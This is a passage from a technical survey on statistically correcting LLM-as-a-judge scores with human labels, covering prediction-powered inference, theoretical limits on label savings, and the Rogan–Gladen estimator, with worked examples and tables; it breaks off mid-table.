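With more systems there is no such shortcut, and the program has to search for the best strengths. The original PPI procedure would have tested every combination on a grid. For 20 chatbots, one strength can be fixed at zero because only differences matter, but trying ten values for each of the other 19 would still mean testing 10¹⁹ combinations. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic replaced the grid with an ordinary minimisation, which made corrected rankings of this size practical.

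The random-draw condition also applies to pairs. If the chatbots a leaderboard compares next depend on earlier votes, the pairs are no longer independent draws. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings from votes collected this way.

### How much Boyeau and colleagues gained

Boyeau and colleagues tested tuned PPI on three tasks. For each task, they started with a large set of real labels, hid most of them, and repeated the estimate over 250 random splits to compare the results with the answer from all the labels.

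| Task | Source of the cheap labels | Quantity estimated | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five image classifiers on ImageNet | Each classifier's own confidence | Accuracy | About 50% |
| Seven models that predict protein fitness | Another protein model, VESPA | Correlation with laboratory measurements | About 50% |
| Twenty chatbots, 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes | GPT-4o-mini | Bradley–Terry strengths | 20% to 25% |

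The ImageNet test used the classifier's own confidence in each answer instead of a separate judge. The classifier's average confidence is a rough estimate of its accuracy, and the labelled images are used to correct it. With 10,000 labelled images, the gain fell to 29%. The variance formula predicts part of this fall, because labelling 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images left only 40,000 unlabelled.

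On the protein task, plain PPI did worse than the laboratory measurements alone, and the 50% gain appeared only with tuning. Even a mediocre protein model gave a 10% gain. When the predictions were unrelated to the measurements, their weight fell to zero and the estimate was about as precise as without them.

The smallest gain was on Chatbot Arena, the most relevant test for language-model judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 200 human votes gave the same precision as 240 to 250 would have without a judge. Gains with other judges were between 20% and 35%. The tuned rankings were also closer to the ranking from all 16,000 votes, and the 90% intervals for the models' strengths contained the true values 90% of the time. The running example's gain of 61% is therefore optimistic for this kind of data. Noise in single votes is probably part of the reason, since it also limited the saving with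 crowd workers in 2018.

### An early use: ARES

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, November 2023) applied PPI to systems that search a document collection and have a language model write an answer from what they find. ARES trains small judges on machine-written questions and answers. The judges assess whether the retrieved passage is relevant, whether it supports the answer, and whether the answer addresses the question. PPI then corrects each system's scores with human labels.

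In the main test, Saad-Falcon and colleagues built nine mock systems with known success rates from 70% to 90%. ARES ranked them more accurately with 300 human labels than a direct comparison did with 1,350 (150 per system), a 78% reduction. Much of this reduction comes from using one set of labels for all nine systems. Because a shared set cannot be a random sample of each system's outputs, PPI's guarantee doesn't cover the individual scores.

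They also used the labelled set to decide when to stop training the judges, so the labels used to correct the judges had already slightly influenced them. Even so, the intervals for real systems contained the true score more than 95% of the time and were 6 to 7 points wide on average. The researchers said the method needs at least about 150 labels.

### PRECISE: several labels for each query

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapted PPI to product search, for a shopping application that Amazon runs in India. To evaluate product search, people label each returned product as relevant or irrelevant to the query. The usual score, Precision@K, is the share of relevant products among the top K results, averaged over queries.

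The unit of sampling in PRECISE is the query. A hundred queries with four products each yield 400 labels, but the sample size n is 100 because the four labels for one query are not independent. For each query, the method requires the human Precision@K and a matching figure from the judge. The judge, a language model, labels each product and adds a phrase such as "Probably" or "Almost Certain", which a program converts into a probability of relevance.

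To turn these into a score for the query, Divekar and Majumder list every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant products. They compute each pattern's probability, assuming the products are independent, and average the precision over the patterns, weighted by those probabilities. Only the K products on the list affect the score, so they need just 2^K patterns, or 16 for four products, whereas covering a whole catalogue of millions of products would be impossible.

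Precision@K does not require summing over the 16 patterns, because the sum equals the average of the four probabilities, whether or not the products are independent. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the result is 0.6. The patterns are needed for scores that are not averages, such as the probability that at least one of the four products is relevant. If the products are independent, that probability is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 99.3%, but without independence it could be different.

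Divekar and Majumder tested the method on ESCI, a public set of Amazon shopping queries, with 30 human-labelled queries and 60,000 that only the judge had labelled. The standard error of Precision@4 was 4.45 points with the human labels alone and 3.50 with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. Human labels alone would need about 48 queries to reach 3.50, because the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size. Running the judge on 60,000 queries cost $946, which is expensive for saving the labelling of 18 queries. They report almost the same result with 3,000 judge-labelled queries, which would cost about $47.

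Another comparison in the same paper casts doubt on the 3.50. It gives Sonnet a standard error of 3.45 with 300 judge-only queries, 3.67 with 3,000 and 4.45 with 60,000, and the last is exactly the figure for human labels alone. More verdicts should not make a well-tuned estimate less precise, so something besides their number must have differed between the runs. Divekar and Majumder also adjusted the judge's probabilities with isotonic regression on the same labelled queries that they used for the correction. This is another case of double-dipping, and it could matter with only 30 queries.

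In production, the team had to choose between two ways of rewriting customers' queries, many of which mix English with Hindi words in Latin letters. The first translated the Hindi and corrected mistakes. The second also kept Indian terms such as "kurti", which appear untranslated in the catalogue. Experts labelled the results for 100 queries in two hours, and the judge labelled 8,400 more. PRECISE estimated that the first version scored 0.9 points higher than the second and 5.0 higher than the existing search on the top four results, counting partial matches as irrelevant. In a later live test with customers, the first version raised daily sales by 4.1% and the second by 1.7%.

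The live test supports the choice, but the human labels for the 100 queries would have led to the same choice without the judge. Divekar and Majumder computed precision for the top one, two and four results, each under a strict and a loose definition of relevance. The simpler version scored higher on all six measures with the human labels alone, and on three with PRECISE. With the uncorrected judge, the other version scored higher on all six, by 0.2 or 0.3 points.

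## How many human labels a judge can save, 2024 to 2025

When Boyeau and colleagues used 200 human votes to correct GPT-4o-mini's votes on Chatbot Arena, their estimate was only as precise as one from 240 to 250 human votes alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that for pass-or-fail labels, no unbiased formula that uses only the labels and the judge's verdicts beats tuned PPI. They also proved that a judge weaker than the system it evaluates can at most double the value of each human label.

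### The ceiling on precision

Their measure of the gain, the sample-efficiency factor, is the ratio of variances that Chaganty and colleagues called data efficiency, so a factor of 1.5 makes 200 labels worth 300. For tuned PPI the factor grows with the judge-only set, but it never exceeds

1 / (1 − ρ²).

In the running example ρ² is 0.385, so the ceiling is 1.63. The 10,000 verdicts already give a factor of 1.61.

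Dorner and colleagues then considered every unbiased estimator that uses n human labels with their matching verdicts and N further verdicts. The true score and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are all unknown. The N further verdicts give only the pass rate, which many combinations of these three numbers can produce. A pass rate of 66% could come from a 60% system with the judge from the running example or from a 66% system with a perfect judge. Distinguishing these cases requires outputs with both a human label and a verdict, so the number of such outputs, n, limits the precision of the estimate.

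To find the exact limit, they used the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator. The bound depends on how strongly the probability of the data changes when the unknown numbers change. For the true score, it equals the variance of tuned PPI with the best weight. In 2018, Chaganty and colleagues had proved only that no estimator has a lower worst-case variance, while the new result covers every combination of true score, sensitivity and specificity.

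### Why a weaker judge can at most double the labels

A newly released model may be better than any model available to judge it. Dorner and colleagues express this as the condition that the judge's agreement rate with the human labels is no higher than the evaluated model's true score. For example, on yes-or-no questions where the judge marks an answer correct if it matches its own, the agreement rate is the judge's accuracy, so the condition means that the judge is no better at the task than the model. If the condition holds and the agreement rate is at least 50%, ρ² is at most one half and the ceiling is at most two.

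A version of their proof fits in a few lines. Sort the outputs by verdict, and write r for the share of good outputs in each group. In the running example, r is 82% among the outputs the judge passes and 18% among those it fails. Within a group the human labels still vary, with variance r(1 − r), and the verdict explains none of that variation. With θ for the true score,

ρ² = 1 − (average of r(1 − r) over all outputs) / (θ(1 − θ)).

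Now suppose we replace each verdict with a random label that is "good" with probability r. Such a label is wrong with probability 2r(1 − r), so its overall error rate is twice the average in the formula. The proof shows that if the judge's own error rate is at least 1 − θ, the random label's error rate is too. The average of r(1 − r) is then at least (1 − θ)/2, and therefore

ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2θ).

Putting this into 1/(1 − ρ²) gives a ceiling of 2θ, slightly below two. For a system with a true score of 90%, a judge that meets the condition can multiply the value of the labels by at most 1.8. A judge reaches this limit if it passes 800 of 1,000 outputs, all of them good, and fails the other 200, half of which are good. Labelling the 800 then adds no information, but each of the 200 is equally likely to be good or bad, so the judge's verdict doesn't help predict its label.

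The judge in the running example doesn't meet the condition, because its agreement rate of 82% is above the system's 60%. Its ceiling is still only 1.63, so a judge that is better than the system it evaluates does not always save many labels. If a judge makes ε times as many errors as the system, with ε below 1, the limit is 2/ε. Here the judge errs on 18% of outputs and the system on 40%, so ε is 0.45 and the limit is 4.4, far above this judge's ceiling.

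### High agreement with little saving

The table compares the running example with three judges of a better system. All four judges have a sensitivity of 0.9.

| True score | Specificity | Agreement | Judge bias | ρ² | Ceiling | Most that 200 labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.7 | 82% | +6 points | 0.385 | 1.63 | 325 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 88% | −6 points | 0.241 | 1.32 | 264 |
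| 90% | 0.4 | 85% | −3 points | 0.072 | 1.08 | 215 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 82% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 200 |

The first two rows describe the same judge, which agrees with people more often on the better system but saves fewer labels there. With a specificity of 0.4, the judge still agrees with people 85% of the time but is almost useless, because 93% of the outputs it passes are good and so are 69% of those it fails. Knowing its verdict therefore barely changes our estimate of how likely a person is to call an output good.

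The judge in the last row passes 90% of outputs regardless of their quality. It has the same agreement rate as the judge in the running example and no bias, but it saves no labels. A team that knew the bias was zero could use its pass rate as the score. But the team has to compare verdicts with human labels to learn the bias, and Dorner and colleagues note that measuring this judge's bias is as hard as measuring the true score directly. They prove that such a judge exists for any agreement rate of at least 50% and below 100%.

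A better summary than the agreement rate is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which they call balanced agreement. Writing B for it, and assuming that B is at least 0.5, they show that

4θ(1 − θ)(2B − 1)² ≤ ρ² ≤ 2B − 1.

In the table, B is 0.8, 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5 from top to bottom. The savings in their experiments were much closer to those implied by the lower limit. That limit contains θ(1 − θ), which shrinks as the system approaches a perfect score, so a judge with fixed error rates tends to become less useful as systems improve.

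### Agreement, bias and reversed rankings

Agreement says just as little about bias. If a judge agrees with people on a share r of outputs, all its errors can be wrong passes or all can be wrong fails, so its bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. With 82% agreement, the 60% system could receive any score from 42% to 78%. (The system must produce enough bad outputs for the judge to pass wrongly, or enough good ones for it to fail wrongly.)

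The judge's bias can also differ between systems. At an agreement rate of r, the judge can overrate one system by up to 1 − r and underrate another by the same amount, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), or 36 points at 82% agreement. The best models often differ by only one or two points, so a team relying on agreement alone would need a rate above 99% for every model to rank them correctly.

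This is a worst case, but Dorner and colleagues give a plausible way for a ranking to be reversed. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and we score other models by how often their answers match the judge's. Models A and B get every question right that the judge does, plus some more, so their true scores are 85% and 95%. When A is wrong, the judge is wrong too, and because there are only two possible answers, they give the same one. A therefore matches the judge on the 80% that both get right and the 15% that both get wrong, so its measured score is 95%. B matches the judge on 80% + 5% = 85%. B is the better model but gets the lower score because it makes fewer of the judge's mistakes.

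The human labels would correct both scores, but the judge would contribute almost nothing. In this example the ceiling is 1.01 for either model. The ceiling is at most 1.125 for any judge whose correct answers are a subset of the evaluated model's, when there are two possible answers and accuracy is above 50%.

Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, though earlier research found that when one classifier beats another overall, it is mostly better on individual examples too. Dorner and colleagues tested rankings on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects whose answer key provides the ground truth. Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of the questions correctly, judged the ten best models on a public leaderboard. Its labels changed the ranking substantially but did not fully reverse it.

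They also simulated a judge that gave the correct answer 60% of the time and otherwise chose a wrong answer at random. The ranking stayed almost intact, even though this judge was much less accurate than Llama 3. If the evaluated model's wrong answers match the judge's random ones a third of the time, a model with true score s gets a measured score of

0.6s + 0.4(1 − s)/3 = 0.13 + 0.47s.

This shrinks a ten-point gap to 4.7 points but keeps the order. Errors unrelated to the evaluated models distort a ranking much less than errors the models share with the judge.

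Judges' systematic errors can also produce false differences between groups of human-written texts. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, averaged the scores of six small and mid-sized judges on 860 student essays about four topics. The averaged scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with trained raters, conventionally called substantial agreement. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the raters' scores for the same essays did not (p = 0.47). On a five-point scale, the judges overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points and underrated those about distance learning by 0.06. A test corrected with 30 human-labelled essays per topic found no significant difference.

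### Experiments with MMLU and MT-Bench

Dorner and colleagues estimated how many human labels a judge could save in practice by measuring ρ² on data where they already had all the true labels. Their results for pass-or-fail verdicts are therefore upper limits, and a team with a limited set of items labeled only by the judge would save less.

The judges on MMLU were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Each judge answered the exam itself, and its answers replaced the answer key. The evaluated models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was stronger than GPT-4, to the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The ceiling was below two, often far below, except when the strongest judges evaluated Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

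On MT-Bench, the expert votes were the true labels and GPT-4 was the judge. Dorner's team used the majority vote where several experts had voted, and left out ties. The ceiling came close to two for some of the six chatbots but never reached it. The theorem is probably not the main reason it stayed below two. A chatbot's true score here is its win rate, which depends on its opponents, so comparing it with the judge's agreement rate doesn't show whether the chatbot or the judge is more capable.

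A simpler calculation explains these results better. Suppose each side wins half the votes and the judge errs equally often in both directions. With a for the agreement rate,

ρ = 2a − 1.

Zheng and colleagues reported an agreement rate of 85% for GPT-4, which gives ρ² = 0.49 and a ceiling of 1.96. A judge has to agree with people on more than 85.4% of such pairs for ρ² to exceed one half.

A pass-or-fail verdict leaves out how confident the judge is, so Dorner and colleagues also used graded scores on MMLU. Each score was the probability that the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave to the evaluated model's answer. An answer with a probability of 0.55 scored 0.55 instead of counting as a full pass. Graded scores raised the sample-efficiency factor for every model. The factor remained below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which is about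 5% less accurate than the judge.

The limit of two has a counterpart for graded scores, but it is proven only for PPI. The researchers could not prove that no other unbiased estimator does better. For the condition, they first convert each score into the actual share of good outputs at that score. They then require that random labels drawn with those probabilities agree with people no more often than the system is right.

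### Where the limit of two does not apply

The condition on the judge fails when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise a correct solution, especially if the team gives it the correct answer or trains it on many graded examples. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, its ceiling is 5.1 for a system with a true score of 60%, so a team could save at most about four labels in five. The ceiling falls to 2.5 for a 90% system and 1.3 for a 98% system. In the last case, the judge's 95% agreement is lower than the system's true score, so the limit of two applies again, even though checking is no harder.

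Many companies also deploy models that are cheaper and weaker than the best available, and they can use the best one as a judge. The experiments suggest that a small advantage over the judged model isn't enough. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, the ceiling was below two even when the strongest of the six models judged the weakest.

Evaluators can also divide the outputs into strata, such as subjects, and correct each separately. A judge that is weaker overall may be stronger on some subjects. Dorner and colleagues checked all 57 MMLU subjects. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude or Llama 3.1 405B, the ceiling was below two in every subject, though in most it was higher than for the exam as a whole. When Claude or Llama judged GPT-4, the ceiling exceeded two in six subjects for Claude and one for Llama. These figures leave out the precision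 that stratified sampling can add even without a judge.

The optimality proof assumes that the labelled outputs are an independent random sample. Dorner and colleagues made this assumption explicit in a later revision, which limits the theorem to labels the team does not choose adaptively. The proof also treats the judge as a black box, so an estimator that uses the outputs themselves might do better. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* gives an example.

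That 2026 paper uses features of each pair of answers to predict where a language model's preference will match people's, and relies on the model only there. With 100 to 500 human labels, this method had a lower error than tuned PPI in every setting. Tuned PPI was only marginally more accurate than using the human labels alone, because the model's preferences correlated weakly with people's.

A team that already knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity on this system could calculate the true score from the pass rate without new labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood to build these error rates into the estimate. Such constraints add information only if they come from a source other than the calibration sample, and incorrect constraints can bring back the bias.

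### Squared correlations in 2026

Recent judges have ρ² values both above and below one half, depending largely on the task. They do best where answers are objectively right or wrong. In runs by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% on JudgeBench, which implies a ρ² of 0.86 and a ceiling of 7.2 if pairs and errors are evenly balanced. Under the same assumption, GPT-4o's score of 66.7% implies a ρ² of only 0.11 and a ceiling of 1.13.

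High correlations also occur in ordinary evaluations. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on 100 answers to questions that need several steps of reasoning. The correlations were 0.88 for factuality and 0.86 for fluency, which are 0.78 and 0.74 when squared. The researchers took the first 100 outputs instead of a random sample, so the correlations may not hold for the rest.

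The same researchers report agreement rates of 78.8% to 85.1% on MT-Bench, excluding ties. Under the same assumptions, these rates give a ρ² between 0.33 and 0.49, still below one half. Including ties would probably lower ρ².

The correlation between judges and experts varies more in medical evaluations. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies in which it ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. At the median, ρ² is 0.48, so a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1.9. Three of the studies reported rank correlations, which only approximate the Pearson correlation that determines the saving when estimating an average.

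Several other measurements of ρ² are clearly below one half. In Arawjo's essay study, ρ² was 0.42 for the test comparing topics, which made 30 human labels per topic worth 47. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), three researchers and a judge graded 60 written answers. The judge's grades had a correlation of 0.34 with the researchers' grades, so ρ² was 0.12. The judge was nearly unbiased, with an average 0.26 points too high on a ten-point scale, but it would have saved few labels because the correlation was low. With 60 answers the correlation is uncertain, but even the upper end of its 95% interval, about 0.55, gives a ρ² of only 0.30.

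The choice of human raters can matter more than the choice of judge. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge, the older open model Qwen2.5-32B, with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. Depending on the quality rated, the judge's scores had a squared correlation of 0.19 to 0.37 with the average of three experts, but at most 0.005 with the average of five crowd workers. Using this judge could multiply the value of a team's labels by up to 1.6 if the experts' averages were the ground truth, but would add almost nothing if the crowd's were. Larger versions of the model generally agreed better with the experts but no better with the crowd.

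Noise in single ratings also keeps ρ² down, as it did for the metrics of 2018. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found that a GPT-5 judge tracked a group's average rating about as well as the mean of two randomly chosen people did. For summaries, Chaganty and colleagues found that the variance of people's ratings around the average equalled the variance in quality between outputs. If the same holds here, the squared correlation between two people's mean and the group average is 1/(1 + 1/2) = 0.67. A single person's label has twice the variance of the underlying quality, so a judge as good as two people would have a squared correlation of half that, 0.33, with a single label. Its ceiling on that task would be 1.5.

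Adding more judges doesn't reliably raise the correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2 to 2.5 independent ones. The panel never did better than its best member. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

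## Correcting by error rates or by residuals, 2025 to 2026

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from a cheap test that gives both false positives and false negatives. Lee and colleagues proposed using it for language-model judges in a November 2025 paper, which they later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. PPI averages the residuals, which are the differences between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, and subtracts that average from the judge's pass rate. The Rogan–Gladen estimator instead uses the human labels to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then calculates the true pass rate that would produce the observed one.

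### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Write θ for the true score, p for the pass rate, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity. By the law of total probability, the pass rate is the sum of the good outputs that the judge passes and the bad ones that it misses:

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp) = θ × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp).

Solving for θ gives the estimator:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the running example, the judge passes 66% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The estimate is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36/0.60 = 60%, the same as with PPI.

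Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad outputs equally often, in which case the formula fails. Here J is 0.6, so a one-point change in the true score changes the pass rate by only 0.6 points. Dividing by J undoes this, but it also magnifies any error in the pass rate and in the two error rates.

A medical example shows how large those errors can become. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, use a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. Correcting for these rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, which is larger than the estimate. About four fifths of the variance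 comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because the separate study included only 32 uninfected people.

The formula can also return impossible values. The judge in the running example passes 30% of bad outputs, so it should pass at least 30% of any system's outputs. A pass rate of 25% would give an estimated true score of −8%. With large samples, a negative estimate means the error rates are wrong for this system. Lee and colleagues' code limits estimates to between 0% and 100%, so a team using it would need to check the figure before this limit is applied to notice the problem.

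### The interval, and how to divide the labels

The estimate has three sources of sampling error: the pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. With N outputs in the judge-only set, and n₀ bad and n₁ good outputs in the calibration sample,

variance = [ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁ ] / J².

In the running example N is 10,000, n₀ is 80 and n₁ is 120, so

variance = (0.000022 + 0.000420 + 0.000270)/0.36 = 0.00198.

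The interval is 60% plus or minus 8.7 points, compared with plus or minus 6.8 for the 200 human labels alone and 5.4 for tuned PPI. With this correction, 200 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts give about the same precision as 121 human labels alone.

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* finds that Rogan and Gladen's interval, which treats the estimate as normally distributed, performs poorly. Lee and colleagues therefore use a 2014 refinement. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to the judge-only set, then shifts the interval's centre slightly. In the running example, this gives 59.9% plus or minus 8.9 points. The additions matter more in small samples, where a judge may happen to make no mistakes and the simple formula would treat its error rate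 as exactly zero.

Lee and colleagues also work out how many good and how many bad outputs the calibration sample should contain. For a fairly accurate judge, the interval is shortest when

n₀/n₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √( (1 − Sp)/(1 − Se) ).

The procedure is to label a small pilot set, for example ten outputs of each kind, estimate the error rates and divide the remaining labels by this rule. In the running example, the rule gives 94 bad and 106 good outputs and narrows the interval only from 8.7 to 8.6 points. For a system with a true score of 90%, it gives plus or minus 7.6, compared with 9.0 for an equal split. But a plain random sample, with about 20 bad and 180 good outputs, gives 7.5, so the rule is mainly useful for avoiding an equal split. It is also hard to follow when labelling new outputs, since nobody knows whether an output is good until a person has labelled it. The rule suits a team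 that draws its calibration sample from outputs that people have already labelled.

### Lee and colleagues' tests

Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with 1,000 judge-only outputs and 200 calibration labels, running 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true scores from 0% to 100%. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time at every true score. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few true scores where the judge's errors nearly cancelled out.

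Then they estimated the win rates of six older chatbots on Chatbot Arena, using visitors' votes as ground truth and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In each of 100 random splits, they used a tenth of the votes for calibration. The correction reduced the average bias for all six chatbots, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits. However, the intervals were wide, with average margins of 9 to 13 points.

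That extra noise can do more harm than the bias it replaces. Lee and colleagues counted how often each method put all six chatbots in the right order:

| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Right order, uncorrected | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

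GPT-4.1 already ranked the chatbots well, so with few labels the correction mostly added random error. It helped only when the calibration sample was four times as large.

A team could also use its labels to estimate the score directly, without a judge. Lee and colleagues derived the conditions under which the corrected estimate has a lower variance than this direct estimate. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 85.4%, and the true score must not be too close to 0% or 100%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes about the chatbot Alpaca-13B, and none met the conditions at any true score, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, they tested four judges on GPT-4's win rate, and GPT-4.1-mini met the conditions. It had failed on Chatbot Arena, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

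### Why residuals give a narrower interval

In January 2026, Chen, Lu and colleagues compared the two corrections in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that plain PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples, unless the judge is perfect, and that tuned PPI has the smallest variance any well-behaved estimator can reach with pass-or-fail labels. Dorner and colleagues had proved a similar limit for unbiased estimators. Chen and colleagues' proof also covers the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which the earlier proof does not strictly cover because the estimator has a small bias (about 0.2 points in the running example).

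An identity in Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, makes the first result easy to see. When both error rates come from the calibration sample, the Rogan–Gladen estimate equals

(average human label) + (1/J) × (pass rate on the judge-only set − pass rate on the calibration sample).

The Rogan–Gladen estimator is tuned PPI with the tuning weight λ set to 1/J. In the running example, the best weight is 0.63, plain PPI uses 1, and the Rogan–Gladen estimator uses 1/0.6 = 1.67. The variance is a parabola in λ, lowest at the best weight, which is never above 1. Because 1/J is above 1 for any useful but imperfect judge, the Rogan–Gladen estimator has a higher variance than plain PPI.

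The parabola also explains Lee and colleagues' condition. A weight of zero means using the human labels alone, and the parabola returns to that height at twice the best weight, so the Rogan–Gladen estimator beats human labels only if 1/J is less than 2λ*. With an unlimited judge-only set, λ* × J equals the squared correlation ρ², and the condition becomes

ρ² > 1/2.

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit of two for judges weaker than the system they evaluate, so such a judge never meets this condition. Correcting it by its error rates therefore never beats using the same labels directly, though tuned PPI can still gain something from the judge.

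The Rogan–Gladen estimator is less precise because it uses the 200 human labels only to measure the judge's error rates and leaves out the fact that 120 of the 200 outputs were good. Chen and colleagues show that maximum likelihood, which fits the true score, sensitivity and specificity to all the data at once, uses this information and matches tuned PPI in large samples.

Tuned PPI is not always the best choice for graded scores. The ideal estimator replaces each verdict with the average human label among outputs that got that verdict. In the running example, a pass becomes 0.82 and a fail 0.18. Tuned PPI's single weight is enough for pass-or-fail verdicts because two points lie on a straight line, but if a judge rates outputs from 1 to 5, the averages may lie on a curve. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with three-level verdicts, methods that could follow the curve gave narrower intervals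 than tuned PPI, and all the intervals covered the true value about as often as they should.

They also tried the methods on recent Chatbot Arena votes in which Claude Opus 4 faced Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen3-235B. There were 414 to 494 votes per pair, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. With a tenth of the votes for calibration, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

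| Method | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Tuned PPI | 27 to 30 points |
| Plain PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

An interval 96 points wide is almost useless for estimating a win rate. But tuned PPI did not save any labels here either. The usual formula gives a width of about 24 to 26 points for 41 to 49 human votes alone. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so any correction could gain little from them.

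### When the share of good outputs changes

Lee and colleagues prefer the less precise estimator because teams often reuse old labels after the system has changed. The labelled outputs then differ in make-up from the new ones, which is called distribution shift, and are no longer the random draw that PPI requires.

Suppose a team uses the running example's 200 labels to evaluate a new system with a true score of 90%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the methods give:

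| Method, using the old labels | Estimate for the new system |
|---|---|
| Old human labels alone | 60% |
| Tuned PPI | 71% |
| Plain PPI | 78% |
| Uncorrected verdicts | 84% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 90% |

Tuned PPI does worse than the uncorrected verdicts because it relies on an outdated share of good outputs. The Rogan–Gladen estimator ignores that share, which makes it less precise when the sample is fresh but keeps the outdated share from distorting the estimate here. Its interval is plus or minus 8.3 points with no new labels. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the new system's true score was 50% and the calibration set's ranged from 25% to 75%.

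The estimator also works with a calibration sample chosen by label, for example 100 good and 100 bad outputs. Sensitivity depends only on the good outputs and specificity only on the bad ones, so the proportion of good to bad does not matter. PPI would need to weight such a sample to undo the selection.

The same method works for rating scales if sensitivity and specificity are replaced with a table of how often the judge gives each rating for each human rating. The correction then inverts this table. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible recommendations and a judge that avoided extreme ones. In the simulation, 250 papers deserved a "weak accept". The estimate from the judge's ratings was 312 before correction and 265 after. However, a six-point scale needs 30 separate rates instead of two, so rare ratings require many more labels.

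### When the error rates change too

The protection holds only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that teams use the same judge and prompt on both sets. But a judge's error rates also depend on the outputs it grades. A new system may make mistakes that are harder to catch, or write in a style the judge tends to score lower.

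Even small changes matter, because the estimator divides them by J. Fiedler shows that if the sensitivity on the new system is higher by ΔSe and the specificity by ΔSp, the bias is

[ θ × ΔSe − (1 − θ) × ΔSp ] / J,

where θ is the new system's true score and J comes from the old labels. If the judge's sensitivity on the 90% system is 0.85 instead of 0.9, the bias is 0.9 × (−0.05)/0.6 = −7.5 points, and the estimate falls to 82.5%. That is slightly further from the truth than the 84% the judge would have given with unchanged error rates.

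Fiedler tested the condition on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam whose answer key serves as ground truth. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning. The judge saw the reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. Fiedler treated Qwen as an existing system with labels and Gemma as a newcomer without any, and applied the error rates measured on Qwen to both. On the biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

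| | Gemma | Qwen | Gemma minus Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.746 | 0.988 | |
| Judge's specificity | 0.348 | 0.395 | |
| True score | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Uncorrected verdicts | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
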